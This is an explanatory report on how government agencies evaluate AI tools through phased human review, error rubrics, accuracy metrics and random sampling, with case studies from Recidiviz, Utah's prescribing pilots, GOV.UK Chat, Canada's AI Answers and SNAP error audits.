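Agencies can change the reviewer's role as they gain experience with a system. Recidiviz, a nonprofit that supplies software to US corrections agencies, has published an unusually detailed plan for doing so. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) sets out four phases for releasing a tool that transcribes meetings between officers and the people they supervise, and organises the important information.

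| Phase | Officers testing the tool | Review by people | Weekly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised | 1–2, with Recidiviz present | 100%, within two business days | 20 meetings |
| 2. Limited unsupervised | Up to 5 | 100%, with an automated evaluator running in parallel | 50 meetings |
| 3. Capped unsupervised | Up to 10 | 10%, including all flagged outputs | 200 meetings |
| 4. General availability | Up to 20 | A "statistically meaningful" sample, while the automated evaluator checks everything | None |

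The limits keep the work manageable. If each meeting produces one output, reviewers read at most 20 a week in phase 1 and 50 in phase 2. In phase 3 they read about 20 again, although the tool now handles up to 200 meetings. Flagged outputs count towards the 10%, so if the automated evaluator flagged 15 of the 200, reviewers could meet the target by reading only five of the other 185, which would teach them little about the errors the evaluator misses.

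In the first two phases, Recidiviz's reviewers read every output, but not necessarily before it is used. They have two business days to review a note in phase 1, and an officer may have acted on it by then. Reading every output gives Recidiviz a complete count of the errors its reviewers can recognise, but it may not protect the person whose meeting the tool got wrong.

Reviewers give each output one of three labels. BAD means the output could lead to the wrong administrative response, for example because it says a client uses drugs when the client said the opposite. PARTIAL means the output has significant inaccuracies that cause inconvenience or reduce trust without risking a wrong response, such as a task assigned to the wrong person. GOOD means the output is broadly accurate, with small distortions that a human note-taker might also introduce.

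These labels are more useful than a single accuracy figure because they can separate errors that could lead to someone losing their liberty, such as a false report of drug use, from those that probably won't, such as a wrong timestamp. The line between BAD and PARTIAL can still be hard to draw. Assigning a task to the wrong person might be a nuisance in one case but could make a client miss a parole condition in another.

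The tool must meet one threshold for BAD outputs and another for PARTIAL ones to reach the next phase, and both get stricter as the release proceeds. Inagaki writes that moving on "isn't a judgment call", but gives no figures for the thresholds. At 20 meetings a week, one BAD output is 5% of the week's total, so the result could depend heavily on how many weeks Recidiviz counts.

A "sustained spike in errors" returns the tool to the previous phase, and Recidiviz has criteria for doing this even after full release. Inagaki does not define "sustained". To enforce the rule, a state agency would need to know how many errors, over what period, would trigger it.

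Human review continues in phase 4, partly because the underlying AI models can change unpredictably. Reviewers assess every output that the automated evaluator labels BAD or PARTIAL, and a sample of those it labels GOOD, which may contain errors the evaluator missed.

Recidiviz employs the reviewers, so it judges whether its own product is ready. It is a nonprofit and says it does not pursue growth for its own sake, but it still has an interest in its tools succeeding. The officers who test the tool work for the agencies and attended the meetings, so they may recognise errors that a Recidiviz reviewer cannot. Their feedback is most structured in the first two phases and becomes more occasional as use grows. An agency that wanted independent evidence could have its own staff label some of the same outputs.

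### Utah's prescribing pilot

Nolla Health's AI goes further than Doctronic's because it issues new prescriptions. Its app began prescribing topical treatments for mild to moderate acne in Utah on 5 October 2026. Patients answer questions and scan their faces, and the system chooses from a set of approved treatments.

Utah does not run the service. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes some state rules for 12 months, makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring, and states that the arrangement is not an endorsement.

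In Utah's pilot of AI-issued prescriptions, physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews each one afterwards. In the third, physicians check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which draws on the company's blog post, instead reports reviews at least weekly in the second stage and, in the third, a monthly 10% sample plus every case that involves an escalation or a side effect.

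Nolla has published some of its conditions for moving from one stage to the next. The AI must agree with physicians in 95% of cases, no patient may suffer a serious adverse event, and the state must approve in writing. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. Outsiders can judge these targets, but not Recidiviz's thresholds, which are unpublished. Nolla's first stage also protects patients more directly, because a physician can stop a prescription before anyone uses it.

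Here too, the company helps judge its own system. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, is also on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot. The state receives monthly reports, and the agreement allows Nolla to share data with outside auditors the state has vetted.

Removing the physician from the approval step may raise a separate legal problem. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She asked whether an AI tool can prescribe these treatments or only licensed humans can.

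### What small early samples can show

A hundred patients are enough to expose a common fault. If Nolla's app chose an unsuitable treatment for one patient in ten, physicians would have about ten chances to notice it in the first stage. But a harm that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing among the first 100.

Fadul said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch, and he described the pilot as "a chance to do it live". The company reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. A test of more than 10,000 cases can reveal much rarer errors than the first stage can, if its cases resemble those in Utah and the reviewers judged them carefully.

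Accuracy figures from a different task are less helpful. Doctronic's proposal to Utah cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. The study does not show how well the AI answers the other questions raised by renewing a long-term prescription, such as whether a dose is still safe after months of use.

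An agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight. Five disagreements in 100 would meet Nolla's 95% target whether they concerned the strength of a cream or a missed allergy, although a missed allergy that caused enough harm might fall under the separate rule on serious adverse events. Doctronic grades its disagreements by medical risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update published about three months into that pilot, reports that none of the disagreements ranked above "minor-to-moderate risk", but the office thought it too early for firm conclusions about performance.

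The people who join a pilot may differ from those who use the service later. Utah's AI office acknowledges an "unknown self-selection bias" among Doctronic's users. The first acne patients may also be younger, healthier or more comfortable with apps. Even a large sample of them could give a misleading picture of how the system would perform for everyone else.

The absence of harm in a first stage is also partly due to the physicians, who can reject a dangerous prescription before it reaches the patient. The absence of harm shows that the AI and the physician are safe together, but in the next stage the AI will issue prescriptions without that check. The physicians' rejections in the first stage are therefore better evidence of what will happen in the next than the number of patients harmed.

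The difference mattered in a dispute over Doctronic. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that state officials refused because a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill decision. That reason would no longer hold in the second phase, when physicians review renewals only after the AI has issued them.

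## What evaluators do when they label an output

Someone had to define an error before anyone could count errors in Utah's prescriptions or Recidiviz's meeting notes. That definition belongs in a rubric, the written criteria evaluators use to label outputs. Without a rubric, two evaluators may both mark a summary "poor", one because it gets a fact wrong and the other because it is badly written, and the agency cannot tell the two complaints apart afterwards.

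### A summary of a benefits interview

Suppose an agency uses AI to summarise interviews with people who claim a disability benefit. The example is invented, but audio recording is standard practice at health assessments for several British benefits, according to DWP's *Health assessments audio recordings* (2013, last updated June 2026). DWP has also asked suppliers about software that transcribes conversations and can summarise them.

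The agency first states the intended task in a sentence: "Record everything said in the interview that bears on the claim, attribute it to the right person, and add nothing." This settles some arguments in advance. For example, an evaluator might suspect that the claimant exaggerated, but judging honesty is not part of the task, so leaving that question out of the summary is not an error.

"Is this a good summary?" would still be too vague to answer consistently. The agency therefore breaks the task into questions that a person can answer from the record:

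- Does the transcript support every fact in the summary?
- Is anything missing that could affect the decision?
- Does the summary give each statement to the right speaker?

The evaluator receives the summary, the full transcript and a form. For the first and third questions, the evaluator takes the summary one statement at a time and copies the matching line of the transcript beside it. For the second question, the evaluator reads the transcript and checks it against the summary. Listing the important facts before opening the summary helps with this. It is a form of blind labelling, which means labelling the source material without seeing the system's answer.

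Part of a completed form might look like this:

| Summary | Transcript | Label | Error type | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has had arthritis since 2019. | The claimant gives this date. | Supported | None | None |
| She is able to get in the bath without help. | "I'm not able to get in the bath without help." | Not supported | Contradiction | Major |
| She said she is fine most mornings. | Her sister said this. | Not supported | Wrong speaker | Minor |
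| She takes painkillers twice a day. | The number is inaudible. | Cannot tell | None | None |
| (Nothing) | The claimant has fainted twice while cooking. | Missing | Omission | Major |

The sentence about the bath is the hardest error to notice because it is grammatical and plausible, and repeats the claimant's words but leaves out "not". An evaluator who remembers that the bath came up might tick it. The rubric therefore requires the evaluator to copy out the supporting line, then compare negatives, numbers, dates and names word by word, which makes the missing "not" much easier to see.

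Software that measures how closely a summary's wording matches its source could easily miss this error, because only one word is missing. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, argue that such measures capture surface similarity and miss differences in medical meaning. They had 50 doctors check 450 notes a language model had written from transcripts of medical consultations. The doctors found hallucinations, or content the transcript did not support, in 191 of the notes' 12,999 sentences. Of these, 56 were errors of negation.

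The transcript can itself be wrong. If the transcription software dropped the "not", the summary would match the transcript and the evaluator would label it "supported". Checking against the transcript tests only the summarising. To test the whole process, evaluators have to listen to the recording, at least for the statements that matter most.

### Recording the type and severity of an error

Knowing the type of error helps the agency work out what to repair. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of summaries for newborn babies leaving intensive care, uses three types. An omission leaves out something in the record, an unsupported assertion adds something that is not in the record, and a contradiction conflicts with the record. In that study, an AI model scored the summaries using a rubric that clinicians had designed. Interviews need a further type for statements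 attributed to the wrong speaker.

Counting each kind of error separately can show that a change has reduced one kind while increasing another, or that it has increased them all. Asgari and colleagues had the model extract short facts from each transcript before it wrote the note. Compared with an earlier version, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. Different instructions, which asked for more precise notes in a fixed structure, reduced major hallucinations from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. Each version produced only 25 notes, so the smaller differences could partly be due to chance. The researchers work at Tortus AI, which sells this kind of software.

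Severity depends on what an error could cause. In the benefits example, an error is major if it could change the decision on the claim, so leaving out one three-letter word is major, while a misspelt street name is probably minor. Recidiviz's labels also separate errors that could lead to a wrong response from those that are only a nuisance.

The doctors in the study by Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment "if left uncorrected". That condition matters because an evaluator who assumes that an official will spot the mistake could grade almost anything as minor. The grades would then reflect the evaluator's trust in the official instead of the seriousness of the errors.

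By this standard, 84 of the 191 hallucinations were major, or 44%. The doctors also found 1,712 omissions, of which 286, or about 17%, were major. Omissions were less likely to be major, but there were so many more of them that they produced over three times as many major errors. An agency that checked only whether each statement in a summary was true would have missed most of the major errors.

Average severity can also be misleading. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, which covers 100 hospital visits, reports that errors had a low potential for harm on average. A few of those errors could still be dangerous, so an agency should count its major errors separately.

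### Settling disagreements and revising the rubric

A second evaluator now labels the same summary without seeing the first evaluator's form. They agree about the bath and the fainting but disagree about the sister. The first evaluator graded that error minor because somebody did say the words. The second grades it major because an official may treat the sentence as the claimant's own admission that she can cope.

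Agencies can settle such disputes in several ways. Asgari and colleagues referred their disagreements to a senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience. *WikiChat* (2023), a study of a chatbot that draws its answers from Wikipedia, had three people grade each claim and used the majority's label. Voting is quick, but two hurried evaluators can outvote the one who noticed the missing "not". If the answer is in the record, someone should look up the line. That won't settle the dispute over the sister's remark, because both evaluators have read it correctly and disagree about its importance.

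A disagreement like this usually means the rubric has a gap. The agency could add a rule: "If someone else's statement about what the claimant can do appears as the claimant's own, grade the error major." It should keep both original labels, since the disagreement is evidence of how clear the first rubric was. It also needs to relabel earlier summaries that the new rule affects. Otherwise an apparent rise in major errors might come entirely from the change in the rubric's wording.

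*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) followed this process with ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. Two researchers each labelled 20 answers, sentence by sentence. Their agreement score was 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement, and they judged this too low to continue. They went through every label, resolved the conflicts and rewrote their criteria. After relabelling 10 of the answers, they tested the new criteria on 20 fresh ones, and only then divided the rest of the 517 answers between them. The fresh answers matter because two people who have just discussed an answer will probably agree about it, even if the criteria are still vague.

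A small pilot can reveal many of these gaps before the main exercise starts. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) piloted its instructions for labelling chatbot conversations. It gave evaluators a definition and examples of each behaviour to look for, and divided the labels among separate tasks. In the benefits rubric, the sentence about the bath would be a good example of a contradiction.

### Preparing the evaluators

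Evaluators need a way to record that the evidence does not settle a question. The number of daily painkillers in the example is inaudible, so "supported" and "not supported" would both be guesses. *WikiChat* let its graders mark a claim as correct, incorrect, or lacking enough information to verify. Agencies should count the "cannot tell" labels and read some of them. A cluster of these labels may mean that the recordings are bad or the question is unclear, but a tired evaluator can also use the option to avoid difficult cases.

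Evaluators also need to know the subject. In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) tested GOV.UK Chat with common tax questions. It asked whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister, and the chatbot said no. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) explains that tax law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, so the giver may owe tax. A layperson could easily label the answer as correct, because no money changes hands. Similarly, an evaluator needs to know about benefits to decide which omissions from an interview summary could affect a claim.

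Specialists still need training in the rubric, because they can't know from expertise alone where an agency has drawn the line between major and minor. *WikiChat*'s graders were crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. They completed 7 training tasks and then 22 test items, and only those who scored at least 90% could start the real work. An agency can write similar test items by deleting a "not" from a sound summary.

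People who pass a test at the start can still lose attention over the following weeks. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) therefore included two attention checks in the form on which people labelled chatbot errors. These were clearly marked, so they would catch someone clicking without reading but would not be a good test of whether a careful reader could find a subtle mistake. Unmarked items with known answers, mixed in with the ordinary work, test that better.

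### Classifications, chatbot answers and risk scores

Labelling a classification takes less time, because the evaluator compares one category with one piece of source material. When people claim Employment and Support Allowance, a British benefit for people with health conditions, DWP's software matches the condition they type in to the closest entry on a central list. GB News' *DWP explains how new AI tool will make decisions* reports that 87% of the matches are correct. An earlier version got 35% right, and staff had to change the other 65% by hand, according to DWP slides published by UKAuthority.

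The closest match may still be wrong if the claimant's condition is not on the list. An evaluator who has to choose from the same list may pick the same poor match, which will then be counted as correct. A "none of these" option lets the evaluator record that the condition is missing. Evaluators also need subject knowledge here. The slides mention both "chronic fatigue" and "chronic fatigue syndrome", and a layperson may not realise that the first is a symptom and the second an illness.

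To label a chatbot's answer, an evaluator has to find the relevant guidance, which may be spread over several pages, and decide what the user needed to know. LITRG told GOV.UK Chat about a pension of £33,000 and asked whether the winter fuel payment, a contribution to pensioners' heating bills, had to be paid back. The chatbot began with a firm "No", which was right only if the person's total income stayed below £35,000, and the question mentioned only the pension. The answer later suggested checking the threshold and linked to the correct guidance. A rubric needs a rule for answers that start with a misleading statement and partly correct it later.

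The rubric should also separate accuracy from satisfaction. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* asked evaluators to imagine they were the chatbot's user and judge how happy they would be with the response. Many people would be happy to be told that they owe no capital gains tax, even if the answer was wrong.

Risk scores are even harder to label, because evaluators may learn the outcome late or never. Suppose a system gives a tenant a 30% chance of falling behind with the rent within six months. Evaluators cannot label the score as right or wrong on the day it is produced. Even after six months, one tenant's payments cannot prove a 30% estimate right or wrong, so the agency has to check whether about 30 in every 100 tenants with that score fell behind. If the agency helped those tenants during the six months, it may never learn what would have happened without the help.

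Evaluators can judge whether a case deserved attention, given what the agency knew when it was scored. They should see only the evidence available then, because knowing that a tenant later fell into debt makes the warning signs look more obvious than they were. Their labels show whether the score agrees with the judgement of trained staff, who may themselves be poor at predicting debt.

### The evaluation of GOV.UK Chat

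Human experts have assessed GOV.UK Chat since its first trials in 2023. Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that the answers were not accurate enough for GOV.UK and that a few included invented information. Some users played down the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that by late 2024, specialists from HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, were helping to score the answers.

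Two public pilots followed. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version, and the team reviewed and scored 419 conversations and 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in the GOV.UK app, and the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope.

The people who checked answers included content designers, who write and organise GOV.UK's guidance, and subject specialists from several departments. According to the Government Digital Service, the manual evaluations covered accuracy, completeness and the quality of the interaction. Assessors could call an answer "accurate" only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. The latest accuracy score by this measure, published in March 2026, is 90%. In its account of the pilots, the Government Digital Service does not separate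 the specialists' scores from the automated evaluators' scores, or say how many assessors there were.

The strict definition of accuracy makes 90% more impressive than it might look, but it also groups very different failures together. When GOV.UK doesn't fully answer a question, the developers want the chatbot to give a partial answer and acknowledge the limitation. An assessor may have to mark that answer inaccurate, just like one that wrongly tells someone no tax is due. Severity grades would distinguish the two, but the published results don't include any.

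The 90% is also an average across all topics. LITRG's tests suggested lower accuracy on tax, though it used a much smaller sample and gave no figure. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) reports similar criticism from the tax expert Dan Neidle, whose examples included wrong guidance on who qualifies for tax-free childcare. A handful of bad answers cannot disprove a 90% score, but they give the service a reason to publish results by topic, especially as ICAEW's *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* lists tax among the subjects people asked about most after the chatbot's quiet release in March.

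### Sentence-by-sentence labels in Canada

Canada's government has tested a similar chatbot, AI Answers, and has published more detail about its labels. Experts score each sentence and each link separately. Lisa Fast, who worked on the system, explains in the conference abstract *Sentence by sentence* that one wrong sentence in an otherwise correct answer can make someone lose a benefit. Separate scores show developers exactly what to fix, but evaluators still have to consider the whole answer because these scores don't show when a condition is missing. Fast also describes software that applies the experts' scores to similar later answers.

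Accuracy was 94%, 95% and 96.7% in three successive trials, according to the Canada.ca Experience Office (2025). Evaluators labelled 994 of 2,866 answers in the second trial and 1,155 of 3,222 in the third, although software scored 174 of those 1,155. The number for the first trial is uncertain. Canadian Digital Service's *AI Answers* (2025) puts it at 800 of 1,763, or 45%, while the Experience Office gives both 800 and a share of 13%. The Experience Office's figure of 30% for all three trials fits the 13% share. By July 2026, a fourth trial had taken place and specialists from 15 departments had helped with the labelling, according to FWD50's *Build experts into AI. Don't bolt audits on* (2026).

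The Canadian evaluators could also label an answer "golden", meaning fully correct and useful. In the second trial, 95% of answers counted as accurate but only 80.5% as golden. Many of the answers that were not golden were probably true but less helpful than they should have been. In the third trial, the most common complaint about answers labelled "needs improvement" was that they linked to a general topic page when the user needed a specific one. GOV.UK Chat's standard for "accurate" may be closer to Canada's "golden" than to Canada's "accurate", so readers cannot tell which chatbot is better by comparing the British 90% with the Canadian 96.7%.

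Labelling also exposed mistakes on the government's own websites. The department responsible for employment benefits found outdated instructions for submitting forms. An answer that repeats such instructions matches its source but still misinforms the user, so evaluators need a separate label for faulty guidance and someone with the authority to correct the page.

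## How labels become an error rate

A completed form covers only one summary, so the agency has to label many outputs to find out whether the system does its intended task. It then turns the labels into figures, such as the accuracy scores that Britain and Canada published for their chatbots. Those figures depend on how the agency counts, which outputs it picks and who does the labelling.

### Precision, recall and F1

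The simplest figure is accuracy, the share of outputs that evaluators label correct. It can mislead when a system looks for something rare. If one message in 50 is urgent, a system that never flags anything is 98% accurate but misses every urgent message.

Precision and recall avoid this problem because they leave out the easy cases, in which the system and the evaluator agree that there is nothing to find. A true positive is an item the system picks that matches the reference label. A false positive is an item the system picks wrongly, and a false negative is one it should have picked but didn't.

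- Precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)
- Recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) works through an example consultation with four possible themes, A to D. For one reply, the reviewer assigns themes A and C, while Consult assigns only A. That makes one true positive (A), no false positives and one false negative (C). Precision is 1 ÷ 1 = 1, because everything Consult assigned was right. Recall is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, because Consult assigned half of the themes the reviewer did. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67.

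F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would be, so a system that does badly on either gets a low score. If one message in 50 is urgent, a system that flags every message has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.02. The ordinary average of those is 0.51, but F1 is about 0.04.

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit the task. DWP's flags for urgent messages have a recall of 79.7% and a precision of 15.3%, so their F1 is low, at about 0.26. But a department may reasonably accept many false alarms to miss fewer people in danger.

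Britain's Department for Transport made a similar choice for its own consultation tool, which works much like Consult. Its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) treats recall as the main measure of the tool's draft list of themes, because the department worried most that the tool would miss themes that human analysts had found. Low precision was harder to interpret, because an extra theme might be the tool's invention or a real one that the analysts had overlooked.

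Both evaluations calculate F1 for each reply and then average the results, so a long reply with many themes counts no more than a short one. But if neither the tool nor the reviewer finds a theme in a reply, the formulas divide by zero. Incubator for AI leaves such replies out to avoid inflating Consult's score. The Department for Transport gives them a perfect score of 1, and calculates that leaving them out would lower F1 in its live pilots by one percentage point. Two published F1 scores may therefore measure slightly different things.

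### Estimating an error rate from a random sample

Suppose the agency that summarises benefits interviews produces 20,000 summaries a month and has time to label 300. It should use software to draw the 300 at random from the whole month. If evaluators choose the summaries themselves, they may favour short interviews, and if they take the first 300, they will miss anything that goes wrong later in the month. If they label only summaries that another program has flagged, the labels will describe only the flagged ones.

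The evaluators find a major error in six of the 300 summaries. The estimated error rate is therefore 2%, which would mean major errors in the summaries of 400 people a month. Another random sample of 300 might have contained three or ten such errors, so the agency should report a range alongside the estimate.

The usual choice is a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of samples. For six errors in 300, the interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. If the true rate were 0.7%, only about one sample in 40 would contain six or more errors, and if it were 4.3%, only about one in 40 would contain six or fewer. The agency can therefore say that major errors probably affect roughly 150 to 860 people a month.

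The width of the interval depends mostly on the number of labels and hardly at all on the population size of 20,000. With 1,200 labels and the same 2% error rate, the interval would run from about 1.3% to 3%. Halving its width takes roughly four times as many labels.

A sample with no errors also leaves the true error rate uncertain. If 1% of summaries contained a major error, a random sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of containing none. A clean sample of 300 therefore rules out rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence, but a 1% rate would still mean 200 people a month. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation: after *n* labels with no errors, the true rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. To show that fewer than one summary in 1,000 has a major error, the agency would need about 3,000 labels with no major errors.

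These intervals cover only the uncertainty from sampling. Suppose the evaluators could not judge 15 of the 300 summaries because the recordings were inaudible. If the agency drops them, it reports 6 errors in 285, or 2.1%. If all 15 contained major errors, the rate would be 7%. The agency should report how many outputs it could not label, because inaudible recordings may well produce bad summaries.

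F1 has no equally simple formula for its interval, so both British evaluations use a method called bootstrapping. A computer draws a new sample from the labelled replies, putting each one back after drawing it, and recalculates the score. It repeats this many times, and the interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the scores. The Incubator for AI had reviewers check 70,738 replies, and its interval was only 0.005 wide. Even an interval this narrow doesn't account for a mistake shared by all the reviewers, because every new sample would contain it.

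The Department for Transport also bootstraps the share of replies that mention each theme, and gives users of its tool the resulting ranges to convey uncertainty. The ranges show how the shares might vary if different people had replied, but they don't account for the tool assigning a theme too often, because every resample uses the tool's own assignments. The department therefore gives users the evaluation results too.

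### How many replies to read

Sampling can also help people judge whether a list is complete. Before the transport department's tool matches replies to themes, officials read a random sample of replies to check whether the draft list is missing a main theme, and they need to know how many to read.

The department built a calculator that recommends how many replies a reviewer should read. Its staff simulated 200,000 consultations of different sizes and recorded whether a reviewer who read some of the replies would see at least 95% of the themes. They then fitted a statistical model to the results. In the department's example, a consultation has 5,000 replies and 15 themes, each theme appears in at least 5% of replies, and no reply contains more than five themes. The calculator recommends reading 120 replies to be 95% confident of seeing every theme at least once.

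This can be checked by hand. If a theme appears in 5% of replies, the chance that one reply lacks it is 0.95, and the chance that all 120 lack it is 0.95 to the power of 120, or about 0.2%. With 15 themes, the chance of missing at least one is no more than 15 times that, or about 3%. So 120 replies give about 97% confidence. The calculator is slightly cautious, since 112 replies would be enough for 95%.

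The research company Savanta suggested the 5% minimum, and the Department for Transport acknowledges that the results are sensitive to it. If each of the 15 themes appeared in only 2% of replies, a sample of 120 would include all of them only about a quarter of the time, and officials would need to read about 280 to be confident of finding them all. A point made in just 10 of the 5,000 replies would have only about a one in five chance of appearing among the 120. The tool searches separately for rare but important points, which the department calls "golden insights".

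The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises a theme the first time it appears, and that someone can guess the number of themes in advance. Officials may base that guess partly on the tool's own list, which is what they are supposed to be checking. The department therefore treats 120 as a starting point and tells officials who find missing themes to keep reading until no new ones turn up. Users reported that the review took an average of 160 minutes per 100 replies, so reading 120 would take a little over three hours.

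It is much easier to see each theme once than to measure how often the tool assigns it wrongly. If officials checked 120 of the tool's decisions and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.5%, by the rule of three.

### What an average can hide

Counting major errors separately keeps trivial mistakes out of the benefits agency's 2%, but that figure can still conceal other problems.

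The errors may fall mainly on one group. Suppose 30 of the 300 interviews used an interpreter, and four of the six major errors were in those 30. The major error rate is then 13% for people who needed an interpreter and 0.7% for everyone else. Thirty summaries are too few to measure the 13% rate well, since its interval runs from about 4% to 31%.

The agency can label more summaries from the small group than its share of the total, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. Say it labels 200 summaries from each group and finds 24 major errors among the interpreted interviews and two among the others, or 12% and 1%. Pooling the 400 labels would give 6.5%, which is far too high because interpreted interviews are only a tenth of the total. Weighting each group by its real share gives 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 1%, or 2.1%.

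Both British evaluations looked for differences between groups. The Incubator for AI found almost identical scores for people who did and did not report a disability. The Department for Transport found no consistent pattern by age, education, ethnicity or other characteristics, but its test data included only seven people with no formal qualifications and 11 aged 70 or over, too few to analyse separately. It recruited participants through an online research platform, so they probably wrote English and used computers more easily than some people who reply to public consultations.

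An average over time can also hide periods of poor performance. A system with an error rate of 1% for ten months and 7% for the other two has an annual rate of 2%. The rate might rise after an update to the underlying model. The Department for Transport had to rewrite its instructions and repeat its tests whenever it changed models. The rate could also rise because the people or documents the system deals with have changed, which engineers call data drift.

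When DWP used Consult on replies about proposed reforms to disability benefits, it had to test the tool before the consultation closed. Later replies might have raised different points, a risk known as drift, so reviewers checked another 200 replies to each of the 17 questions after the closing date. The scores were no lower than before, which suggested that the earlier results still applied.

A monthly sample of 300 is not very sensitive to changes in the error rate. If the benefits agency found 12 major errors instead of six in the month after an update, its estimate would double to 4%, but the interval would run from about 2% to 7% and overlap the previous month's. The rise might be real or due to chance. A more sensitive test is to run the old and new versions on the same interviews and compare the results case by case.

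The Department for Transport kept a fixed set of human-labelled replies for testing. It ran the theme-finding test five times and averaged the results because the models' answers vary. It also recognised that if developers keep adjusting a system to do well on the same replies, the system may end up working better on those replies than on new ones. An agency therefore needs to test on fresh random samples as well as a fixed set.

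### Reliability and validity

Labels are reliable if the same evaluator would give them again, or if different evaluators agree on them. They are valid if they measure what the agency needs to know.

Reliable labels can still be invalid. Suppose the rubric for interview summaries asked only whether the transcript supports each statement. Two careful evaluators might agree on every label and score the system at 99%, even if many summaries left out important facts, such as the claimant's fainting. Labelling another 10,000 summaries would narrow the confidence interval around that score, but the labels would still not record omissions.

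If evaluators often disagree about which errors are major, the error rate also depends on who labelled the sample. The Department for Transport found that its tool's scores varied between datasets partly because the quality of the human labels varied. It concluded that a perfect score was often impossible because experts can legitimately disagree about what a reply means.

An agency can test reliability by having some of the outputs relabelled. Validity is harder to test because the agency has to look beyond the labels. It could have one group of officials decide a set of claims from the full transcripts, and another group decide the same claims from summaries that evaluators had labelled good. If the two groups disagreed more often than officials normally do, the summaries would probably be missing something that the rubric did not cover.

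### How the United States measures errors in food aid

American officials have decades of experience with sampled evaluation, though mostly of decisions made by people. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households buy food. State agencies decide who is eligible and how much they receive, and until now the federal government has paid for all the benefits. To check the states' decisions, reviewers take a random sample of participating households and recalculate what each should have received.

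To calculate the payment error rate, reviewers add up the overpayments and underpayments in the sample and divide by the total amount paid. Suppose the sample contained three households. The first received $300 but should have had $200, the second received $150 but should have had $220, and the third received $350 but should have had $340. The first two errors are $100 and $70. The third error, $10, doesn't count because it is below the threshold, which is $58 for fiscal year 2026. The total paid was $800, so the payment error rate is 170 ÷ 800, or about 21%.

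*The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) reports that reviewers checked 45,467 cases in fiscal year 2023, out of a caseload of 22.2 million households. Each review took about nine hours, and the paper estimates the total cost at about $100 million a year. State employees review the sample first. Federal staff then re-review about a third of those cases, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) uses both sets of results to calculate the official error rate.

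USDA (2026) put the national SNAP payment error rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion. The rate combines overpayments, which cost the public money, with underpayments, which leave households short of food. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* puts overpayments at 9.28% of benefits and underpayments at 1.33%.

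The rate also has a validity problem because it leaves out eligible families whom a state refuses. The sample covers only households on the programme. Reviewers check a separate sample of refusals, but their findings do not affect the payment error rate. FRAC (2026), an American anti-hunger organisation, points out that the rate does not measure barriers to access or slow processing either. A state that turned away applicants with complicated circumstances could therefore lower its payment error rate while serving eligible people worse.

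### How states biased their reviews

For years USDA paid bonuses to states with the lowest or most improved error rates, and could fine states with high ones. The reviewers therefore worked for agencies that gained if they found few errors. In 1987 a National Research Council panel warned of this conflict of interest and recommended that only federal staff do the reviews.

In all eight states that the USDA Office of Inspector General covered in a 2015 audit, consultants or committees had worked to reduce reviewers' error findings before the state reported them. One committee looked at a case in which a household had received $164 too much. On a consultant's advice, the state averaged the household's child support over a longer period than usual and asked about childcare costs that nobody had reported when the household applied. This cut the recorded error to $84.

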